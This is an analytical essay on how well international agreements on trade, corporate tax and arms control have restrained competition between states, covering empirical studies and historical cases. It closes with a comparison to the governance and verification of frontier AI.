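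A simple model shows why deeper agreements need stronger punishment for cheating. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 per cent when they are not cooperating. After they agree to cut them, either can gain for a while by quietly raising its own again, and the other can respond by suspending the agreement. To protect a 5 per cent cut, the suspension has to last two periods. Larger cuts make cheating more profitable, so the suspension has to last longer. Even ending the agreement for good cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the relationship should hold wherever each side gains by defecting, which excludes coordination problems.

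Few agreements have strong enforcement, so Downs and colleagues could not test this directly. Their best evidence is that governments strengthened enforcement in world trade and in the European Union as the rules became more demanding. These two cases could have other explanations, but they count against the managerialists' claim that enforcement hardly matters.

### How much one signature changed

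Researchers have argued for years over Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding treaty. Countries that accept it promise not to restrict payments for imports and other everyday international transactions. The IMF does not directly reward countries that accept it or punish those that don't.

Von Stein's data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 per cent of yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 per cent. If the treaty caused the whole difference, it reduced restrictions by 50 percentage points. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons had allowed for measurable differences between the countries and estimated the effect at up to 27 points.

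The timing made von Stein suspicious of even that figure. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. IMF staff usually urged a government to sign only after it had removed its restrictions. A government's commitment to open markets, which nobody can measure directly, may explain both the removal and the signature. When von Stein used a statistical method meant to allow for such hidden causes, the estimate fell to about 13 points.

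Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that are already willing to comply and also constrain them after they sign. A government may sign in good faith and later face a crisis in which restrictions look attractive. It will try harder to avoid them because it has staked its reputation on complying. It may also have reformed early because it planned to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before the signature.

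Simmons and Hopkins also disputed the statistics. By their calculation, hidden causes explained only a small part of the gap between the two estimates, and most of it came from how each side had accounted for the time since a country's last restriction. When they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got a result close to the original 27 points.

Such matching works only if researchers have measured everything important. Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, give an example from a study of whether telephone calls persuade Americans to vote. Other researchers matched people who were on a calling list but never reached with people who were not on the list. Neither group had received a call, yet their turnout differed by 5.6 percentage points.

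Braumoeller's team reanalyzed the IMF data using a model that allowed for hidden causes but made looser assumptions than von Stein's. They found that signing made countries 5.9 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, and that an effect of 5 to 10 points lasted about a decade. They estimated that signing would have had a larger effect, 10.5 points, on the countries that didn't sign.

The best current estimate of the effect on signatories is about an eighth of the raw difference. The effect is still real, and fairly durable for a promise that carries no penalty. The early members of an AI treaty will probably also be the governments with the least to change, so a favourable comparison with non-members would not by itself show that the treaty works.

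### What 224 studies found together

Hoffman and colleagues (2022) tried to assess treaties in every field in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effect quantitatively. They excluded case studies and treaties between only two countries. Steven Hoffman has described the ten-year project in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

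The team had published its plan beforehand, in *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. The plan included comparisons by policy field, strength of enforcement and number of countries involved. Publishing it first made it harder for the team to find a pattern in the results and then claim to have expected it.

Only 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Those 82 covered 53 treaties. The table lists the findings by field alongside the counts of enforcement mechanisms from Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. The team counted a treaty as having enforcement if it provided for penalties such as fines or expulsion.

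| Field | Treaties | With enforcement | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Intended effects |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No measurable effect |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 | No measurable effect in any of the four fields |

The trade agreement GATT was among the best performers, as were the treaties behind the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the South American trade bloc Mercosur. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child did worst, with studies linking it to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and suffer little if they ignore them.

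That may be so, but the convention is also very hard to evaluate, because every UN member except the United States has ratified it and researchers have almost no non-members to compare. One study of the Convention against Torture found signatories less likely to torture a year after signing, while another found them more likely to.

Governments can retaliate more easily against breaches of trade agreements than against breaches of human rights treaties. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that WTO members exchange concessions, so each has an interest in the others' compliance and can withdraw its own concessions if they fail to comply. If a government tortures its own prisoners, its treaty partners lose nothing directly and are very unlikely to retaliate in kind.

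But part of the contrast between fields may come from the data. To combine results as different as trade flows and child deaths, the team converted them to z-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error. A z-statistic shows how clearly a study distinguishes an effect from zero, not how large or valuable the effect is. Trade economists have decades of records for thousands of pairs of countries, so they can detect quite small effects. Researchers studying torture have patchy reports from perhaps 150 governments. "No measurable effect" can therefore mean either that a treaty failed or that its effect could not be measured well.

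Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only one of four treaty design features associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no such link. Poirier and Hoffman base their firmest advice on this finding, concluding that future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

That conclusion looks overconfident given the counts in the table. Outside trade and finance, only two of the 33 treaties had enforcement, and both were environmental, so any other advantage those two had would look like a benefit of enforcement. Within trade and finance, as Poirier told Nautilus, treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement. The results are consistent with the argument of Downs and his co-authors but are only weak evidence for it.

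Treaties from smaller forums also did better. Poirier suggests that countries in a small group may feel more accountable to one another, or may already have been like-minded. If they were like-minded, the size of the forum explains less of the result, because its members would have behaved similarly anyway.

The findings on timing have the same ambiguity. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from its signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman and Poirier think that negotiating and signing may change governments' attitudes more than the later legal obligation does. But the same pattern would appear if governments signed just after changing course for other reasons, as many IMF members did.

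### Whether the WTO increased trade

Trade agreements restrain competition between countries over tariffs. A large country can gain at others' expense by taxing imports, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling there. When every large country does this, they all lose. Under GATT, from 1947, and the WTO, from 1995, members promised not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings and, in general, to offer each member the terms they gave the most favoured one.

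*Do We Really Know That the WTO Increases Trade?* (Rose, 2004) found little evidence that WTO membership increases trade, as economists had assumed it did. Rose used data on 175 countries over more than 50 years to test whether members traded more than a gravity model predicted. The model predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. A companion paper, summarised in NBER's *Does the World Trade Organization Actually Promote World Trade?*, found that members' trade policies were no more open than those of other countries.

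Judith Goldstein, Douglas Rivers and Michael Tomz replied in 2007 that Rose had misclassified many countries. Colonies, newly independent states and provisional members often had GATT's rights and obligations without being formal members. Rose counted them as non-members, which made non-members look as open to trade as members. When Goldstein, Rivers and Tomz counted them with the members instead, GATT appeared to have increased trade substantially.

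Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025), in *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, collected 2,547 estimates from 71 papers. In the average estimate, membership raised trade between two members by 23 per cent and trade between a member and an outsider by 14 per cent. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results, perhaps because the debate began with a null result.

Estimates of the WTO's effect on trade vary greatly with method. One important choice is whether to include domestic sales. If a tariff cut leads a German shop to stock Italian shoes instead of German ones, a dataset that records only cross-border trade misses the drop in sales of German shoes. Papers that leave out domestic sales tend to find a smaller effect.

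Campos and colleagues also made their own estimates, using data on domestic sales and controlling for lasting characteristics of each pair of countries. They found that trade between members rose by 54 per cent in one version and 38 per cent in another. The lower estimate excludes the general growth of cross-border trade since the war, which probably includes some of GATT's effect. The higher estimate may include growth caused by cheaper shipping. The gains were two to three times as large in farming and manufacturing as in services, and tended to be smaller between two rich countries than between pairs that included a developing country.

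Rose's null result has therefore not held up well. The newer estimates are less secure than experimental evidence, because countries often join the WTO as part of wider reforms and nearly every country now belongs, leaving few non-members for comparison. But on balance, a large body of research supports a substantial effect.

In *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data* (2014), Ralph Ossa calculated what would happen if cooperation on tariffs collapsed. In his model of the United States, China, the EU, Japan, India, Brazil and the rest of the world, the tariff that best serves a government acting alone averages 62 per cent. In a full trade war, tariffs average 63 per cent and welfare, as governments weigh it, falls by 2.9 per cent. Further negotiations could raise welfare by only 0.5 per cent. On these figures, governments had already secured most of what cooperation on tariffs could give them.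 But the calculation values all tariff cooperation, some of which might survive without the WTO.

### Retaliation, and the tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The WTO has no police and cannot impose fines. If a country loses a case, the complaining country may raise tariffs on the loser's goods by an equivalent amount. Under GATT, the accused country could veto the ruling, and Downs and his co-authors count only one use of sanctions in GATT's history. Under the WTO, a ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

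Downs's team argue that equivalence is the wrong standard for deterrence, because a penalty must cost the offender at least as much as it gained from the violation. The size of the complaining country also matters. In 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on steel after the EU won a case and threatened duties on about $2 billion of American goods, many of them from politically important states. Antigua and Barbuda won a case over online gambling and in 2007 received permission to retaliate by $21 million a year, far too little to change American policy.

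Enforcement was already failing when the recent tariff conflicts began. The United States had blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal court, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. A country that loses a case can therefore avoid a final ruling by appealing.

In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from nearly every country. The Budget Lab at Yale University estimated that the average American tariff rose from about 2.5 per cent at the start of the year to about 17 per cent by the autumn, the highest since the 1930s. China matched the early increases, and both countries' tariffs on each other passed 100 per cent before the two governments agreed in May to reduce them. Canada retaliated too, but the EU and Japan accepted higher American tariffs in exchange for a cap on them. The US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency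 law behind many of these tariffs did not authorise them, and the administration turned to other laws.

This shows that the system could not hold its most powerful member to its promises. It does not disprove the estimates of Campos and his co-authors, which are averages over seven decades in which the United States mostly supported the system. Ossa's full tariff war did not follow, because other countries mostly did not change their tariffs on one another. The WTO calculated in 2025 that 72 per cent of world goods trade still took place on its standard terms, down from about 80 per cent.

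Habit and law may have contributed to that restraint, but so may self-interest, since a government facing new American tariffs has good reason to keep its other markets open. China's experience looks more like reciprocity than WTO enforcement. The United States partly backed down after China, a rival of similar size, matched its tariffs without waiting for a WTO ruling.

### Taxing what another country gives up

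Governments have also competed for companies by cutting taxes. According to the OECD, the average official tax rate on company profits fell from about 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2021. Companies can also move profits on paper without moving any work. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman estimated in *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023) that multinationals shifted 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

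In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Governments put it into effect through their own laws, many of which began to apply in 2024, including those in the EU, Britain and Japan. The agreement does not oblige a country to charge 15 per cent, but if it charges less, others may collect the difference.

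| Host country's choice | Host collects | Others collect | Company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent tax, before the minimum | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 per cent tax, with the minimum | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 per cent tax, with the minimum | 15 | 0 | 15 |

The parent company's home country has the first right to collect the 10. If it declines, other countries where the group operates can collect it under a backstop rule. Either way, the company pays 15, so a host that charges only 5 attracts no companies and gives up the 10 to other governments. The host does better to collect the 10 itself, even if it never wanted the agreement. This design overcomes the free-riding in Barrett's model, where staying outside a treaty was usually the most profitable choice.

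Several tax havens responded this way. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15 per cent for large groups from 2025. Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates introduced top-up taxes from the same year. The timing and the precise rate make it unlikely that they would have done this anyway, so the selection effect is less of a worry here than in most treaty studies.

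There is much less evidence on revenue. OECD economists predicted in January 2024 that the tax would raise between $155 billion and $192 billion a year, or 6.5 to 8.1 per cent of the world's corporate tax revenue. Companies had until the end of June 2026 to file their first returns, which cover 2024. The average official rate has been fairly steady since 2021, but this may be partly because governments had pandemic debts to pay, and a stable official rate may hide new exemptions.

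The rules still let governments compete in other ways. A company can exclude from the minimum tax profits equal to a small percentage of its wages and of the value of its buildings and machines, so low taxes can still attract factories. The rules also treat some cash-like tax credits more favourably than ordinary tax cuts. To attract a company, a government can therefore charge it 15 per cent and return some of the money as a subsidy.

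The most serious gap is the exemption for American multinationals. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the backstop rule to these companies. It dropped the proposal after the other G7 members agreed in June to exempt them, and the wider negotiating group adopted the exemption in January 2026. Other countries can still tax profits that an American multinational earns on their territory, but they can no longer collect a top-up on profits it earns elsewhere.

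The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but it bases the tax on a company's average tax rate worldwide. Suppose a company earns 100 in a country with no tax and 100 in one that charges 28 per cent. Its average rate is 14 per cent, which is roughly enough to avoid owing the US government more. Under the international rules, it would owe 15 on the profits in the country with no tax.

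The exemption loses some revenue and also weakens the mechanism in the table. If Bermuda dropped its tax on American groups, no country except the United States could collect any of what it gave up, so a low rate could attract those groups' business again. Havens still have a reason to keep the tax, because it raises money, but much of the pressure that made them introduce it has gone.

Export credits are an older example of restraint without a treaty. Governments often lend cheaply to foreign buyers of their countries' aircraft or power stations, and in the 1970s they undercut one another. Since 1978 an informal arrangement among rich exporting countries has set minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. WTO law strengthens the arrangement by permitting interest rates that follow it, which might otherwise count as illegal subsidies.

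Andrew Moravcsik's case study *Disciplining Trade Finance* (1989) describes the arrangement as effective, but nobody has a firm estimate of its effect. Falling market interest rates in the 1980s would have shrunk the subsidies anyway, because the subsidy is the gap between the market rate and the rate the borrower pays. China, now one of the largest lenders, never joined, and talks on rules that would include it stopped in 2020.

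### What made restraint easier

Governments compete on trade and tax mostly through measures that outsiders can see. Tariffs appear in published schedules and tax rates in laws. Outsiders can check them without inspecting military sites, so the tension between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control hardly arises. Subsidies are harder to see, and much of the remaining competition has shifted to them.

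Responding to a breach also does little harm to the responding government. A top-up tax raises revenue for the country that collects it. Retaliatory tariffs raise prices for a country's own consumers, but they please its producers, and the government can remove them later. In Barrett's model, by contrast, punishing a defector also hurts the punishers.

A few large markets can usually set the terms, because companies everywhere want access to them. Dependence on its market also let the United States raise its tariffs and obtain its tax exemption, and neither agreement prevented this. These cases are also not a random sample, since scholars study successful agreements partly because they succeeded.

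An agreement on frontier AI could imitate the tax rules by letting members refuse market access to any model whose developer had not passed an agreed test. Members would then have to give up that model, which might be the best available, so they would lose more by enforcing the agreement than they do by collecting a tax. They would also need to know that the test results were honest and that the developer was not training something more powerful elsewhere, neither of which they could learn from a published schedule.

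## Arms agreements: what they limited and where rivalry moved

Rival governments have managed to limit warships, missiles, biological weapons and poison gas, even though they do not publish details of their weapons as they do their tariffs. Some of these limits held for decades, but governments often responded by competing in areas the agreements did not cover.

### Battleships, then cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships larger than any afloat. By 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. That November the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), including some still under construction.

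The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy in February 1922 that limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships and aircraft carriers.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years. Japan accepted a smaller navy partly because the United States and Britain promised not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

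The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Governments told one another the size of each new ship when they began building it, and they could roughly check these figures using naval attachés, newspapers and public budgets. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so nobody could hide an extra one. Hiding extra weight was easier, and Italy and Japan both built cruisers well above the permitted weight.

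The battleship race stopped for about 15 years. The treaty was probably not the only reason, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for the American programme and Britain had heavy war debts. But each of the three countries would have found it hard to stop while the others kept building.

The rivalry soon moved to other ships. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each and limited their guns, but not their number. Navies started building cruisers up to the maximum size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to cap their number because Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes and the United States wanted fewer, larger ones. A 1930 conference in London set limits of 18 heavy cruisers for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, but France and Italy did not accept them. The United States and Japan also each turned two unfinished capital ships into aircraft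 carriers, as the treaty allowed. Japan used its two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

The agreement worked only as long as Japan was willing to remain the third naval power. Many Japanese officers had resented the ratio from the start, and they gained power after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Less than a year later Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

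### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 governments considered putting atomic energy under international control, a far more ambitious step than agreeing on a tonnage ratio. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how it came to offer to give them up.

In March 1946, a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The committee, whose advisers included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed this because it thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

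Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, made it tougher. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators that the Soviet Union could not veto. The plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a plan in the opposite order. All countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

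The order of the steps mattered because either side could stop halfway. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then withdraw with its bombs intact. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its uranium and its secret research to bargain with, and that the plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

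In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The talks produced no limits, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials expected. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

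Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have helped. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would probably have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman found the same difficulty in arms control generally. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case, especially when historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

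They find it more instructive that the Baruch Plan got as far as it did. The war had just ended, people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and the scientists who built it were campaigning for international control. These conditions turned an idea that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy. But Baruch and his advisers supported control only on terms that required no real sacrifice from the United States, and they abandoned it once the Soviet Union refused those terms. A disaster involving AI might likewise make radical proposals popular for a while, but their supporters might not agree on what they were willing to give up.

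### From counting launchers to counting warheads

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and tubes in submarines) for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, tightly limited defences against missiles, because each side would have wanted more missiles to overcome the other's defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and American advantage together in that treaty.

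The two countries used satellites to check compliance with the freeze, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellite photographs showed silos but not how many warheads were on the missiles inside. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles carrying several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. By replacing single-warhead missiles with missiles carrying three, a country with 1,000 launchers could have 3,000 warheads without digging another silo. During the 1970s the American arsenal of long-range warheads roughly doubled to about 10,000, and the Soviet one roughly tripled to about 7,000.

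The United States had been testing multiple warheads since 1968, so the freeze did not cause this change, but it left both sides free to continue. American negotiators also had little interest in restricting a technology in which their country led.

Later agreements also limited the warheads, which required much closer inspection. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the banned SS-20 looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25 but carried a different set of warheads. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the radiation that came through the missile's container.

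| Agreement | Limit for each side | Checks | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Launchers frozen at roughly their existing numbers | Satellites | Warheads per missile, and bombers |
| START I (1991) | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and on-site inspections | Short-range weapons and warheads in storage |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year | Short-range weapons, warheads in storage and some new weapons |

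These figures depend on the treaties' counting rules. Under New START, for example, each bomber counted as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, and almost all the reductions were American and Russian. Treaties explain only part of this decline. The Cold War ended, the Soviet Union ran out of money and then collapsed, and in 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. The figures are also subject to the same selection effect as studies of trade and tax treaties. But agreed limits and inspections did give each side more reliable information about the other's forces than it could have gathered alone, so each could plan for the arsenal its rival had instead of the largest one it might have.

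New START's inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) concludes that agreements between two countries can avoid the gridlock of larger negotiations but may break down over events unrelated to the weapons.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits while the two countries negotiated, but Trump declined, according to Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wanted a new kind of arms control that included China. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, probably fewer than a thousand, but is adding to them quickly. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile, and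 the United States is planning a much larger missile defence system.

In September 2026, the White House called for arms control talks between the United States, Russia and China (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit*, 2026). On 19 November, the three presidents met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

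Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called hard to do. China has traditionally refused to negotiate until the two larger powers make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, which may be a small opening for talks or may mean nothing. The five recognised nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results, so another dialogue is weak evidence that limits will follow.

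### Germs without inspectors, gas with them

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire category of weapon but gave nobody the power to inspect. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its officials thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary.

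The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not inspect the site. The facts emerged only after scientists from the programme defected and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

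Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected a draft in 2001. It argued that visits would expose commercial secrets and defensive research without catching a government determined to cheat. The concern about cheating has some force, because a laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and grow a new one from a small sample.

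The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, went much further. It created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and the industrial plants that handle certain chemicals, and inspectors visit these sites. The rules are strictest for chemicals with few peaceful uses. Eight countries declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and the OPCW watched the weapons being destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

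The inspectorate could confirm that members had destroyed what they declared, but not that they had declared everything. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed all its stocks, and in 2018 Britain blamed it for poisoning a former spy with a Novichok nerve agent. Soviet chemists had reportedly designed these agents partly to avoid the lists of banned chemicals. OPCW members added them to the lists in 2019.

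The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which should help find hidden stocks. But as of 2021, no member had ever requested one, according to a source cited in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Governments may fear that inspectors would find nothing and so clear a guilty country, or that the accused country would demand an inspection in return.

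Inspections may not account for the whole difference between the two conventions, because other conditions differed too. Chemical weapons are much less useful against troops with masks and protective suits, and Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stock in 1985, before the convention existed. Large stocks of gas are also easier to find than germs. The European Leadership Network (2024) points out that governments designed the biological convention when two superpowers dominated the world and the chemical one when the United States alone did. The Soviet Union of 1972 would almost certainly have refused the inspections that Russia accepted in 1993. Inspections allowed governments that already wanted to disarm to prove it, but they did not create that desire.

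### Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was meant to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The five countries that had already tested such weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire any, accepted IAEA inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

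In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens could probably build them. No country has built a bomb while under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and its inspections, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Only North Korea has left the treaty. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* recounts that North Korea first announced its withdrawal in March 1993, after inspectors caught it hiding plutonium work, and completed the withdrawal in January 2003, after American officials confronted it about uranium enrichment. It tested a bomb in 2006.

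Inspectors have missed important violations. After the 1991 Gulf War, they found that Iraq had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and might have been less than a year from a test. Until then, the IAEA had mainly checked that declared sites were what countries claimed. It now also looks for undeclared sites, but it still largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007.

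Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to measure the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they counted, six had linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven had found mixed results or no clear link. The selection effect is again the obvious problem.

To separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from countries' existing intentions, Fuhrmann and Lupu used yearly data on each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify. They compared members with non-members that seemed similarly likely to join, so that the two groups should have had similar intentions. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member a 1.14 per cent chance, about a sixth as high. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls the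 study the most advanced of its kind but doubts that any statistical method can settle whether the treaty reduces proliferation.

The doubt arises because researchers cannot see why governments join the treaty or stay in it. One government signs because it has never wanted a bomb. Another wants one but signs under pressure from allies, and inspections then stop it. A third inherits the treaty and would like to leave, but does not dare. All three appear in the data as members without bombs, though the treaty restrained only the last two. Governments also hide their intentions, so matching countries on visible characteristics may miss the difference that matters most. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that an unmeasured factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result, but a secret wish for nuclear weapons, or the lack of one, could well have an effect that large.

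Few countries have ever pursued nuclear weapons, and historians disagree about when some of their programmes began and ended. Reclassifying a handful of cases can therefore change a study's result.

Some countries' decisions support the sceptics. The research behind The National Interest's *To Go Nuclear or Not* concluded that the treaty had no effect on West Germany's or Australia's decisions. American pressure is another explanation for restraint. In a book reviewed by ISSF, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that governments expecting American sanctions often never start a weapons programme, so there is little evidence of the threats that succeed.

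This explanation conflicts less than it appears to with the view that the treaty worked. Inspectors provided much of the evidence on which other governments based their pressure on North Korea and Iran. The treaty has no penalties of its own, but it helps governments decide whom to penalise. It has probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, though by less than Fuhrmann and Lupu estimate if their figures include the effect of American threats or of intentions they could not measure.

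### How AI compares

Some military technologies are easier to limit by agreement than others. Four features explain much of the difference so far, and AI is unusual in most of them.

| | Can outsiders count it? | Main rivals | Military value | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | Yes, years before completion | Five navies | High in 1922, then falling | None |
| **Nuclear missiles** | Launchers easily, warheads only with inspections | Two, now becoming three | Very high, but it levels off | Some shared materials and technology |
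| **Biological weapons** | Hardly at all | Two in 1972, potentially many | Uncertain | Very wide |
| **Chemical weapons** | Large stocks, but not small ones | Eight declared possessors | Low against protected troops | Very wide |
| **Frontier AI** | Large data centres, but not capability | Two states and several companies | High and still rising | Almost everything is shared |

AI chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both are expensive and countable and come from a few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they are not radioactive. The number of chips, like the number of missile launchers in 1972, is also a poor measure of what each one can do. An agreement that counted only chips would leave developers free to get more out of each one with better methods, much as SALT left the superpowers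 free to put more warheads on each missile.

Measuring a model directly is harder than measuring a warhead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. Methods for looking inside an AI system cannot yet prove to everyone's satisfaction that it is safe. A trained model, like a germ culture, can also be copied and hidden. Its owner can delete one copy in front of inspectors and keep another on a small disk.

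If verification proves too hard, governments can use weaker measures instead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that in that case researchers draw on nuclear experience with shared norms, transparency and contacts between experts. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 is one such measure.

AI's main advantage for reaching an agreement is that only a few states lead its development. Two governments negotiated SALT, and Coe and Vaynman's theory of the NPT, which CSIS finds convincing, is that the same two worked together to restrain their allies. The United States and China could similarly agree on limits and use their control over chips and markets to spread them. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies are developing AI. An American president could order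 the army to stop building missiles, but would probably need new laws to stop several competing companies, and the companies would lobby against those laws.

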